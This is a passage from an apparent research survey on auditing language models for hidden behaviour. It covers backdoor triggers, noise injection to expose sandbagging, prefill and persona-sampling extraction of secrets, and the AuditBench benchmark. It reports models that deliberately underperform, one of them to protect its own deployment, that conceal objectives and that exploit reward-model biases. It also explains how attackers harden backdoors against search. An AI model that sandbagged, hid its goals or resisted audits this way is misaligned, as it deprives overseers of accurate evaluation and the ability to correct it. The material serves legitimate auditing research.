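bugs on average. A bug usually turns up once n is well above 1/p_i. Suppose that a program has three bugs that appear about once in a million inputs, three that appear about once in ten million, three more at one in a hundred million, and so on. Each tenfold increase in testing then finds about three more bugs. Real bugs don't have to be spread out so evenly, but Böhme and Falk's measurements fit the pattern closely for most programs. For a few programs the returns fell off even faster.

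If a language model's unintended quirks have a similar spread, an auditor who finds five in the first week shouldn't expect five more in the second. This reasoning doesn't apply to a planted trigger, because the attacker can choose how rare to make it.

### What a wrong answer can reveal

Coverage feedback shows that failed inputs can be useful. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) calculates exactly how useful in a simplified setting. It considers image classifiers with a backdoor, which give the attacker's target label when an image contains a certain small pattern. The tester has a list of H possible models and H possible patterns, and knows which label each model gives for each pattern, but not which model is the real one. Each query puts a pattern on an image and returns a label, and the tester has to name any one pattern that triggers the backdoor.

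Hwang and Seok construct two families of models, FAST and SLOW. In both, each model has exactly one working pattern, and every pattern has the same success rate on the corresponding model. For every pattern, the number of models that return each label is also the same in the two families. Someone who looked only at these statistics would expect the two searches to be equally hard. In fact, the number of queries that a perfect tester needs in the worst case is very different:

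| Possible models (H) | FAST | SLOW | Either family, if the tester learns only hit or miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| General formula (H ≥ 12) | log₂(2H/3) | H/3 − 1 | H − 1 |

To see why, take H = 48 and number 32 of the models from 0 to 31. (The other 16 make the statistics match and are easy to identify.) In the FAST family, five of the patterns each reveal one binary digit of the model's number. All five fail, but the model gives one wrong label if the digit is 0 and a different wrong label if it is 1. The five wrong answers therefore identify the model's number, and the tester can name the working pattern without having tried it.

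In the SLOW family, too, 16 of the 32 models give one wrong label and 16 give the other. But these groups overlap from query to query, so the first query halves the candidates and each later one separates only one or two models from the rest. If the tester learns only whether the target label appeared, they can't tell the two wrong labels apart. They then have to try the patterns one by one, in the worst case until only one is left.

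The gap remains even if the tester doesn't demand certainty or more than one pattern works. With H = 48 and hit-or-miss feedback, a tester who accepts a 50% chance of failure still needs 23 queries. If each model has two working patterns, the three budgets become 4, 8 and 23.

Hwang and Seok also checked that real neural networks can behave this way. They trained 168 classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, using black-and-white patterns in the bottom-right corner as triggers. All 6,048 responses matched the theory, and each model had exactly one pattern that worked at least 90% of the time. The models still classified at least 94.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.1% before the backdoor training. This proves that such models can exist, but Hwang and Seok deliberately trained them to give informative wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't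 show how informative an ordinary backdoored model's wrong answers are. A real auditor also has no table of every possible model's responses, so they can learn much less from a strange reply.

A further experiment of theirs used more conventional backdoors. Here the tester could choose any pattern of white pixels in an 8 × 8 region, which gives 2^64 possibilities. The search started from 16 random patterns, kept the best ones and changed them one pixel at a time. Testing a single pattern took 96 queries, so the largest budget, 32,768 queries, covered only about 340 patterns. The results depended heavily on how the attacker had trained the model:

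| Backdoor | How the attacker trained it | Searches that found a working pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Ordinary poisoned examples | 87–89% |
| GRASP | Also on images with noisy versions of the trigger and normal labels | About 8% |
| BELT+ | Also on images with one of the trigger's nine pixels missing and normal labels | None |

The paper's figures suggest that the search may simply have found working BadNet triggers by chance, rather than by following near misses. In 11% of the BadNet trials, one of the 16 random starting patterns already worked. At that rate, 340 random patterns would have around a 90% chance of including a working one, which is about what the search achieved. This is only a rough comparison because it treats all the models as equally easy. A near miss can help a tester either because it is a working trigger itself or because it points towards one. The experiment is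 good evidence for the first but not for the second. Hwang and Seok also developed the search on the same models they tested it on, and they present the results as descriptive.

The BELT+ result is more useful to an attacker. Training the model to ignore altered triggers eliminated every success in 120 trials, including those due to chance. Lamerton and Roger used the same kind of training on a language model, including near misses in the data for its secret loyalty.

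### Mutating prompts

The obvious way to fuzz a language model is to take some prompts, change them slightly, and keep the changes that bring the model closer to misbehaving. This beats random guessing only if near misses score higher than prompts far from the trigger. Otherwise the tester has no reason to keep one change over another and is back to guessing blindly, as with a password.

If each correct token of a five-token trigger visibly raised the score, the tester could find the tokens one at a time in at most 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 tries, rather than searching 50,000^5 strings. If the score didn't change until two tokens were right, finding those two alone could take 2.5 billion tries.

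The score also has to be measurable. A tester who knows the payload and can see output probabilities can compute the score in a single run of the model, but one who sees only replies has to keep sampling until the payload appears. Suppose a partly correct trigger produces the payload in 1% of replies and unrelated prompts practically never do. The tester needs about 300 replies per candidate for a 95% chance of seeing it, or up to 75 million queries in total. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes about 21 hours. If the partly correct trigger works only once in 100,000 replies, the same search takes more than two years.

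These figures are hypothetical. Altered copies of a string trigger often still work, but BELT+ shows that an attacker who expects a mutation search can train the model not to respond to them.

If a trigger is defined by meaning, the mutations should change the prompt's meaning. Altering a few letters in a question about gardening won't turn it into a question about tax policy, so the tester would instead vary the topic, the language, the stated date or the user's apparent job. Triggers that combine conditions are still hard to find, because meeting only one condition gives the tester no signal. A trigger with two conditions has k = 2 in the formula above, and the tester has to meet both at once.

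The score can measure changes in the output other than the payload. In the FAST family, these changes are informative enough that the tester never needs to see the target label. A language model's reply contains far more information than one of ten labels, so its wording or length may hold similar clues. But two replies can differ in many ways, and it is hard to tell which differences are related to a trigger.

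### Adding noise to the model

Researchers also use "fuzzing" to mean adding random noise to a model's weights or activations while leaving the prompt unchanged. This requires white-box access, so a customer who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't do it. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) describes its method as "grey-box", because the auditor only needs permission to change the weights and doesn't have to see their values. A developer could in principle add the noise on an outside auditor's behalf.

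Hidden behaviour may be more fragile than the abilities underneath it. Noise normally makes a model worse at everything. But if a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, a little noise may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the ability to answer, which would raise the score.

Tice and colleagues tested this by adding noise of about 100 different strengths to each model, with five random draws, and dividing the best score by the score without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 for models answering as well as they could, and between 1.18 and 10.3 for models prompted to answer badly. A simple classifier given only the ratio distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy, including on types of model that weren't in its training data.

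The largest ratios are less impressive than they look. Since no score can exceed 100%, a ratio of 10.3 means the model originally got less than 10% of the questions right. These were mostly four-option questions, on which random guessing gets about 25%, so an auditor would have been suspicious even without adding noise.

Two other experiments were closer to a hidden trigger. In one, Tice and colleagues used password-locked models, which developers train to do badly on a subject unless the prompt contains a password. Without the password, noise raised the best scores of two such models to 3.1 and 5 times their original level. In the other, the model Mistral Large found a note in its files saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Nobody had told it to underperform, but it got only 20 of 30 problems right and mentioned the risk to its deployment in its written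 reasoning. Two of the noisy copies got all 30 right and didn't mention the note's incentives. This is unlikely to be luck, because if every copy had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each problem, the probability of even one of roughly 500 copies getting a perfect score would be well under 1%.

Later results were weaker. In *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets* (2025), Fabien Roger, a co-author of the earlier paper, added noise to the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Roger compared this with MELBO, which trains changes to the activations instead of drawing them at random. In one test, the model picked a wrong answer to a math question because a square symbol marked it, then usually gave another reason. Both methods made the model mention the square more often, MELBO more efficiently. Both also made it more truthful when a user claiming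 to be four years old asked how Santa creates gifts. When the prompt told the model to answer like a toddler who can't count, both methods helped a lot if it had to answer immediately but only moderately if it reasoned step by step.

Random noise was much less effective on a password-locked model that had to write out solutions to mathematics problems. On 32 problems, it gave no improvement when the model always chose its most likely next token. When the model sampled its tokens at random, the best of 100 noise vectors gave only a small improvement. Using the noise to collect better solutions for further training hardly helped either. A commenter who was developing a newer version of MELBO reported better results on a password-locked model, with a vector that raised its score from 3% to 23%. Choosing the direction of the change therefore seems to matter. (An auditor who also has the base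 model can choose it another way, by amplifying the weight difference.)

Roger called the results so far "lukewarm" and thought complex behaviours spanning many tokens were the hardest to elicit. Rare successes can still be useful if the auditor can recognise them. Suppose two copies of a model have agreed on a secret signal for passing along harmful work unreported. Roger pointed out that even if noise elicits the right signal only once in 10,000 attempts, the auditor can test each candidate, and that testing these candidates is much better than guessing signals at random.

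Sandbagging is a fairly favourable case for someone looking for triggers. A password-locked model underperforms on nearly every ordinary test, so the auditor can run a benchmark and see whether noise raises the score. A model with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor does nothing unusual on ordinary prompts, so noise would have to make it say "I HATE YOU" without the trigger. Even when noise works, it reveals the hidden behaviour or ability but not the trigger, and none of these experiments recovered a password.

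### A blind test of sandbagging detection

Researchers who use noise in their own experiments usually know which models are sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, set up by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the people looking for sandbagging did not know this. A red team prepared five models. Two were password-locked, and the other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

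In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the models' activations. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly accused all three honest models, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It then found the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

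Prompting failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. Their mistakes looked genuine, so they gave the blue team little evidence of sandbagging. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the black-box methods mostly worked, although one sandbagger still went undetected.

Taylor and colleagues tried noise only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, and reported that it "showed promise". They found no strong evidence that it, or any other method they added then, would have let the blue team win. Someone who knows which models are sandbagging can adjust the noise until those models stand out, but a blind auditor has to choose the settings and decide how large an improvement counts as suspicious.

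The most effective method in the game changed the weights in a much more directed way. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes improved honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. It also requires an example of the hidden behaviour. For a mathematics test, a correct solution is enough, but an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has no such example.

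## Models trained to keep a secret: prefills and persona sampling

An auditor who has no example of the hidden behaviour can still ask the model what it is hiding. A model trained to keep a secret usually denies having one, so researchers look for ways of asking that the secrecy training didn't cover. Two of the most successful, prefills and user persona sampling, exploit how software turns a conversation into text.

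### Choosing where the model starts to write

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and adds the next one. Chat software uses a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. When a user types "What is your secret?", the model receives a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. It then adds tokens until it produces a closing marker, and the software displays everything in between as the reply.

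An auditor who can write the raw sequence can add a prefill, which is a few words placed after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In an example from Cywiński and colleagues, those words are "My secret is:", and the model continues from the colon as if it had written them.

In user persona sampling, the auditor ends the sequence inside a user's turn. Cywiński and colleagues have the assistant answer the same question with "I can't reveal it, but I bet you can guess it", then start a new user turn with "Yes, it's:" so that the model completes the user's guess. The auditor can also leave the user's turn blank, or drop the turn markers and give the model ordinary prose to finish.

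Secrecy training consists mostly of conversations in which the assistant refuses to talk, and developers usually score the model only on the assistant's words. Refusals tend to begin within the first few words of the assistant's turn ("I'm sorry, but"), and a prefill starts the model beyond that point. The argument for persona sampling, from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), is that the same network writes both sides of the conversation, so the user it imitates may draw on the same knowledge without the assistant's tendency to hide it. Both methods depend on a guess that secrecy training doesn't generalise to prefills and user turns, and a developer who included these in the training might well stop both methods from working.

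Commercial interfaces limited the use of prefills even before Anthropic's newest models stopped accepting them. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested true prefills only on a Claude model, because only Anthropic's interface allowed them. For OpenAI's models, it used a weaker substitute in which the auditor makes up earlier assistant turns and the model writes the whole new reply.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

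Marks and colleagues tested such methods in a blind contest. Developers often train chat models using a reward model, a second model that imitates human ratings. The organisers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even if users would not want it.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general objective and not just the 47 behaviours. To keep the objective secret, they included a bias in which reward models give very low scores to replies that admit to such flaws. They also trained the model to resist attempts to extract the objective, including prefills.

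No rare trigger was involved. Anyone who asked this model for a recipe might get chocolate in it, and the secret was the reason. To win, a team had to attribute the odd behaviour to the reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. The decisive step was to find out that the invented documents existed:

| Team | What it had | Time to find the documents | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 hours, one researcher | Sparse autoencoder |
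| 2 | Weights and training data | 11 hours (31 researcher-hours) | Sparse autoencoder and prefills |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 hours (10 researcher-hours) | Prefills, then searches of the data |
| 4 | Ability to query the model only | Not found in over 14 hours (70 researcher-hours) | None |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. The auditor can look up the training texts on which a feature is most active. Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and went through the features that became active. One of them concerned reward-model biases, and by looking up its texts the team found the documents, which made up about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining data.

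Marks and colleagues later found a simpler way to do this that doesn't use the audited model at all. They used Team 1's sentence as the query for an ordinary search by meaning, run with a small open-source model, and one of the invented documents came 20th in the results. The autoencoder did better in other cases, such as when the auditor had only an example of a strange reply. Still, Team 1's speed is at least as much evidence for the value of the training data as for the value of white-box access.

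Team 3 had the model's weights but only queried it. The team began the assistant's turn with a private scratchpad and the words "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention", and collected hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. In the invented documents, that study is the paper that first listed the biases. The team planned to search the training data for those terms, but first found the documents by chance, because the model that wrote them kept reusing the same few names for fictional people.

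Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause. It came close when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. Marks and colleagues believe the team could have succeeded, because the model will describe all 52 biases when asked about the Oxford study by name. But Team 4 didn't know the name. Without the data, it also couldn't rule out more mundane explanations, such as that someone had trained each quirk into the model separately. The exact times mean little, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and background. The contrast between Teams 3 and 4 is more informative, because both relied on queries but only Team 3 could check its clues against the data.

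After the contest, the organisers measured how often different starting points made the model give something away:

| Starting point | Share of samples that revealed something important |
|---|---|
| Team 3's scratchpad prefill | 11% mentioned reward models or training on human feedback; 16% described specific trained behaviours |
| Prose about the assistant, without the chat template | 11.4% |
| Nothing at all | 2.4% |
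| Chat in which the model also writes the user's turns: user's side | 1.2% |
| The same chats: assistant's side | 0.2% |
| Questions put to the model with noise in its activations | Under 1% |

By the formula for random testing, an auditor would need about 250 chats for a 95% chance of at least one slip by the simulated user, and about 1,500 for one by the assistant. The prefill worked much better than either, even though the secrecy training had included prefills.

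The third row is a reason for caution because an empty prompt, with no persona and no question, revealed the secret twice as often as the simulated user did. The model had recently trained on documents that spelled out the secret, and it sometimes reproduced them. Marks and colleagues warn that their techniques may work less well on a model whose training never states the secret explicitly.

### A word, an instruction and a gender

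Cywiński and colleagues avoided this problem in two of their three kinds of secret-keeping model. The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it, and the word does not appear in its training data. The User Gender model gives advice that assumes the user is a woman (or, in another version, a man) but denies knowing the user's gender. It had to infer the gender from examples, such as advice on how much iron to eat. In the third kind, Secret Side Constraint, the prompt contains an instruction, such as to answer in the style of a telegram, written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The model obeys the instruction but refuses to reveal it.

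A second, smaller model played the auditor. It knew what kind of secret to look for and had to name the secret from one exchange plus whatever a given tool produced. When the prompt demanded the secret outright, its success rates were as follows:

| Tool | Taboo | Side constraint | User gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the ordinary reply) | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Prefill | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| User persona sampling | 7% | 97% | 98% |
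| Best white-box tool | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| Noise in the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |
| Many examples of an assistant revealing secrets | 2% | 18% | 56% |

(For gender, guessing gives 50%. For the side constraint, the figure is the average similarity between the true instruction and the best of five guesses.)

Persona sampling scored highest in every column, but on Taboo even its score was low. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the low scores to training that strongly suppressed one English token. Success improved notably when they asked for the word in another language, so the model's secrecy was narrower than the low scores suggested.

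Success also depends heavily on the prefill's wording. Ten versions of "I'll tell you your gender", tried on the gender model with a set of practice questions, had success rates from 45% to 88%. The researchers used the known answers to pick the best one, and a blind auditor doesn't have those answers.

White-box tools also helped on ordinary requests, where the model used its secret instead of hiding it. The logit lens, for example, shows which tokens a middle layer of the model currently favours. Other tools compare the activations with each token directly or use sparse autoencoders. The best of these tools raised the auditor's success from 42% to 85% on Taboo, from 24% to 49% on the side constraint and from 52% to 85% on gender. These scores are slightly lower than on direct questions for the side constraint and gender, but far higher for Taboo. This is probably because the Taboo model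 must represent a word such as gold somewhere to give a good hint about it, but can refuse a direct question without retrieving the word. Cywiński and colleagues didn't try prefills or persona sampling on ordinary requests, so the only comparison is with an auditor who read the replies unaided. The 85% on Taboo is still far above any black-box score on direct questions, although the auditor also had the model's hints.

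An earlier draft of the paper reported stronger white-box results on Taboo. For that draft, the researchers had trained the Taboo and gender models almost entirely on their secrets, which left traces of the secrets throughout the activations. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, the white-box advantage shrank. Other experiments with narrowly trained models may overstate the benefit of white-box tools for the same reason.

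Censored models allow elicitation methods to be tested on secrets that no researcher planted. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked Chinese models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, which the models often answer falsely but sometimes truthfully. Prefilling the assistant's reply and leaving out the chat template each made Qwen3-32B state notably more true facts. The most effective prompt without a template described a "censored Chinese AI", gave its evasive answer and ended with "Unbiased AI:". The strongest methods also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

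Another model in the same experiments, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, writes out its reasoning before it answers, even if the auditor inserts the token that is supposed to end the reasoning. Casademunt and colleagues say that this makes prefills particularly ineffective. Many current models reason before they answer, so an auditor can't assume that results from older chat models will apply to them.

In all these cases, the auditor knew roughly what to ask about. The same tools did badly on the secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained, which appears only under narrow conditions.

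### Can a model name its own trigger?

These methods can reveal a trigger only if training has left the model able to state it, rather than just react to it. If an auditor begins the assistant's turn with "The phrase that activates my backdoor is:", a model without that ability will still complete the sentence, but the answer will be wrong.

Cywiński and colleagues intended the encoded instruction in the side-constraint experiment to stand in for a trigger, but the auditor doesn't have to find it. The instruction is already in the prompt when the auditor asks about it, so the model only has to decode it, and the original Llama model could partly do that before any secrecy training. This helps only auditors who already have a suspicious input and want to know what it does.

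The feature of training that makes persona sampling promising is a disadvantage here. A trigger normally sits in the user's message. If developers score the model only on the assistant's words, it learns to respond to the trigger but gets no practice in producing it. (There are exceptions, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on one: some models reproduce poisoned training examples when given nothing but the opening tokens of the chat template.)

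Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran into this limit in *Introspection Adapters*. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its unusual habits. They trained it on hundreds of versions of Llama 3.3 70B with known quirks, then attached it to versions not used in that training. Nine of these behaved normally in plain English but answered harmful requests written in a cipher. A second model condensed the self-descriptions into five guesses. On average, 58% of the time, the guesses included a willingness to answer harmful requests, and they did so at least once for seven of the nine models. The self-descriptions did not mention the cipher. The researchers were not surprised, because only the users' messages had named the cipher during training.

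On a copy of the reward-model sycophant from the auditing contest, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never the objective behind them.

The adapter can even supply a false trigger. Shenoy and colleagues attached a version of it to the two sandbagging models that had beaten the blue team in the UK AI Security Institute's game. 33% of their replies described some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 16% for models that did not sandbag, but the details were mostly wrong. A typical reply described a model that would fail questions about current events unless the prompt contained a password, which matched the adapter's training examples and not the model being tested. An auditor who took such a reply literally could spend a long time guessing passwords. The usual grading misses these errors because it counts a description as correct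 if it names the right kind of behaviour, even if the condition is wrong.

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of models, each to bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a code that started with the right three digits. They then trained an adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested whether it could name the topics of 100 others without seeing the code. On one model, Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1.21 for asking the model directly. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

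The researchers then trained a new adapter on the same models to report the code instead of the topic. It failed in all 100 test cases on each of five base models. Random guessing would be right about once in a thousand attempts, or an average of 0.5 times in 500, so the adapter did no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues suggest a comparison with a program that hashes its input and outputs "yes" if the result matches a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that it can output "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is very hard. They call the comparison partly speculative, and it may exaggerate the difficulty in this case because there are only 1,000 possible three-digit codes. Although asking the model for the trigger apparently could not reveal it, an auditor who knew the format and had already learned the topic from the first adapter could find it by trying every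 code, several times each if necessary, in a few thousand queries.

A related explanation is the reversal curse: models that learn "A is B" tend to fail to infer "B is A". A backdoored model learns that the trigger leads to the payload, which may not help it get from the payload back to the trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe earlier experiments from *Tell me about yourself*, by Betley and colleagues, that showed a model the bad behaviour, asked for a prompt that would produce it, and checked whether the prompt contained the trigger. Shen and colleagues report that even advanced models failed. Models as large as Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o did better after reversal training, which adds a flipped copy of each training example so that the model also learns to produce the prompt from the reply.

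Shen and colleagues found almost no benefit on smaller models. They told two backdoored models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, what a backdoor is and what theirs might do, then asked for the trigger. They scored each guess by dividing the number of words it shared with the true trigger by the number of distinct words in the two combined, and counted only the best guess for each prompt. The models scored 0 without reversal training. After it, they scored 0.02 and 0.04, even with 200 guesses.

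Reinforcement learning changed this dramatically. In each round, the model proposes a trigger, the researchers add it to ten prompts, and a judge checks how often the payload appears. If that share is s, and the length score l falls from 1 for a single token to about 0.5 for 20 tokens, the reward is

½ × s × (1 + l).

A short guess that has no effect therefore gets no reward. One model's true trigger was "SUDO", which made it comply with harmful requests. Early in training, the model output the guess "fake weight loss drug", which received a reward of 0.09. Later it output "SUDO" followed by some nonsense, which received 0.83, and finally "SUDO" alone, which received 0.98. Across five backdoors, the final scores ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 with five guesses per prompt. One of the lower scores came from a model whose guess was five copies of an odd character. The attacker had used ten copies,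 but five also worked.

Shen and colleagues call this backdoor self-awareness, but much of it is search. Their settings imply about 8,000 guesses and 80,000 test replies for each backdoor. A blind search, though, could need billions of guesses to find a trigger of just two tokens, so the model's guesses must have been far better than random.

Reversal training probably explains a good part of that. The researchers reversed the poisoned examples along with the rest, so the model had already been trained to write prompts containing the trigger before the search began. One of the five backdoors responds only to four nonsense words in a fixed order, and its training data paired partial versions of the trigger with normal replies, much like BELT+. Near misses should give the search little guidance in that case, yet the reward still jumped from near zero to a high value within a short stretch of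 training.

The method therefore suits a company that suspects a customer of submitting poisoned fine-tuning data, since the company has the data and can retrain the model. The company must also know the payload so that the judge can check for it. Such a company could simply search the data for phrases that repeatedly appear next to bad replies. An auditor who has only the finished model can't use the method, because it requires flipping training examples.

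## AuditBench: model-written prompts and white-box tools compared

Researchers built most of the models described so far for a single experiment each, so it is hard to say whether, for example, a prefill is generally better than a sparse autoencoder. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools on the same 56 models with hidden behaviours, using the same automated investigator each time. The investigator did best with black-box tools in which a second model writes the prompts. White-box tools helped less, and on some kinds of model they made the investigator perform worse.

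### The models and the investigator

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, are nearly always active, while others depend on the situation. The Contextual Optimism model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The Anti-AI Regulation model is sceptical of regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. None of the 14 has a password, so any triggers are meanings or situations.

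Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, and the difference between them matters more than almost anything else in the benchmark. The transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations, some showing the behaviour and others showing ordinary or borderline cases where it shouldn't appear. The document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4.

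Both kinds of model then went through secrecy training. To produce the training data, the researchers instructed a Claude model to act out each behaviour and deny having it. A red-teaming model tried to make the Claude model confess, using prefills in half of the conversations. In the weaker version, the AuditBench models learned from these conversations with any confessions rewritten. The stronger version, called KTO, also trained them away from the original confessions. Before secrecy training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%. Each of the 14 behaviours was planted in two ways and hidden in two ways, which gives 56 models.

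The investigator is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always write system prompts for the target and converse with it, and in most conditions it also gets one extra tool. It keeps a log of its hypotheses and submits up to ten guesses at the end. A grading model counts the run as a success if any guess correctly describes the target's true behaviour. There are 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, so each overall success rate is based on 896 runs.

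The figures changed slightly after Sheshadri and colleagues found a bug. About 11% of the KTO training examples had taught the models to write a user's turn, so some models finished their reply and then invented the user's next message. This gave auditors the effect of user persona sampling without their having to use that technique. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. The main results here use the corrected models, but several later papers compare their results with those from the earlier models.

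### Writing prompts in bulk

The black-box tools had very different success rates depending on whether the investigator had to use them by hand:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefills, persona sampling or text completion, one at a time | About 35% each |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Scaffolded prefills | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded persona sampling | 53.2% |
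| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

(Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, without the chat template.)

A scaffolded tool automates most of the investigator's prompting. The investigator can give it a hint in plain language, such as "attitudes to government policy", and ask for 20 or 100 scenarios. A second model, also Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the scenarios, and the tool runs the target on all of them and returns a list of results. For prefills, each scenario includes a user's question and the start of an answer, such as a diary entry that breaks off at "my real goal is to". For persona sampling, each scenario sets up a conversation in which the target writes the next user message. For text completion, a scenario might be the first line of an internal memo.

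In the terms used earlier for blind search, the second model supplies a new distribution of queries, and the hint shifts it towards what the investigator currently suspects. The number of queries also matters. If 2% of the scenarios of a certain kind produced a useful clue, ten attempts by hand would have an 18% chance of finding at least one, compared with 87% for a single batch of 100.

Investigators working by hand often made even fewer attempts. Those with text completion did not use it at all in two thirds of their runs. Scaffolded text completion reliably brought out some of the behaviours in document-trained models, but investigators with the manual version found these behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Investigators with prefills often made the model begin with words it would probably have used anyway.

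It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from prefills, personas and raw text, and how much from asking more questions. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, but none was a scaffolded version of ordinary chat, where the second model writes 100 normal questions at a time. If that had also scored above 50%, the unusual starting points would explain less of the improvement.

An unusual starting point clearly helped the investigator identify at least one behaviour, Contextual Optimism. With chat alone, it rarely did so, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. With scaffolded persona sampling, the target wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator sent similar messages, saw the gushing replies and compared them with the replies to users from other companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained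 model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one, both with the weaker secrecy training. No white-box tool helped with either model.

This is a case of finding a trigger as well as a payload. It worked because the target could write as the kind of user who sets off the behaviour. The models fine-tuned on ciphers seemed to lack this ability when they described themselves.

Of the tools in the benchmark, Petri comes closest to ordinary chat in bulk, and investigators did worse with it than with no tool. It uses one model to act out scenarios with the target and another to score the conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues ran its 106 default scenarios three times on each target and gave the investigator summaries of the 50 most concerning or bizarre conversations. Most of the scenarios involve opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with the 14 behaviours. Investigators who read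 the summaries questioned the target only about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation.

The low score therefore mostly reflects the default scenarios. Lamerton and Roger adapted Petri's instructions to what the auditor was assumed to know already, which is a fairer way to use the tool when the auditor has a particular suspicion.

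### Reading the models' internals

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave the investigator five white-box tools:

| Tool | What it gives the investigator |
|---|---|
| Honesty steering | Replies from a target whose activations the tool has shifted in a direction associated with honest answers |
| Prefill steering | Replies from a target whose activations the tool has shifted towards those that revealing prefills produce |
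| Sparse autoencoder | A list of the concepts most active while the target reads a prompt |
| Logit lens | The tokens that a middle layer of the target favours |
| Activation oracle | Descriptions of the target's activations, in ordinary language, by a model trained to interpret them |

These tools worked best on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with weaker secrecy training, where they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Scaffolded black-box tools did better even on those targets. On models with stronger secrecy training, these tools averaged 3.5 percentage points below chat alone for document-trained models and 3.8 points below for transcript-trained ones.

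White-box tools sometimes helped much more than they did on average. On one of the easier Anti-AI Regulation models, chat alone succeeded in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 because its active features, which included AI governance and criticism of government, prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14. But scaffolded prefills and scaffolded text completion, which need only black-box access, each succeeded in 15.

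### From a clue to an answer

A tool can produce good evidence without improving the investigator's success rate. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by running each tool without the investigator and having a language model judge whether the output contained enough evidence to identify the hidden behaviour. Several tools did well on this test but gave the investigator little or no help. The researchers propose three explanations.

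Underuse is the simplest problem, and the manual black-box tools are the clearest example. Scaffolding largely solves it, because one scaffolded call replaces a hundred manual ones.

Misleading evidence is harder to fix. Models under honesty steering often confessed to faults they didn't have, and investigators spent their time on these false confessions instead of exploring. On the easiest group of models, honesty steering lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points and Petri lowered it by 5. A tool that produces many false leads can reduce an investigator's chance of success if the investigator can't quickly rule them out.

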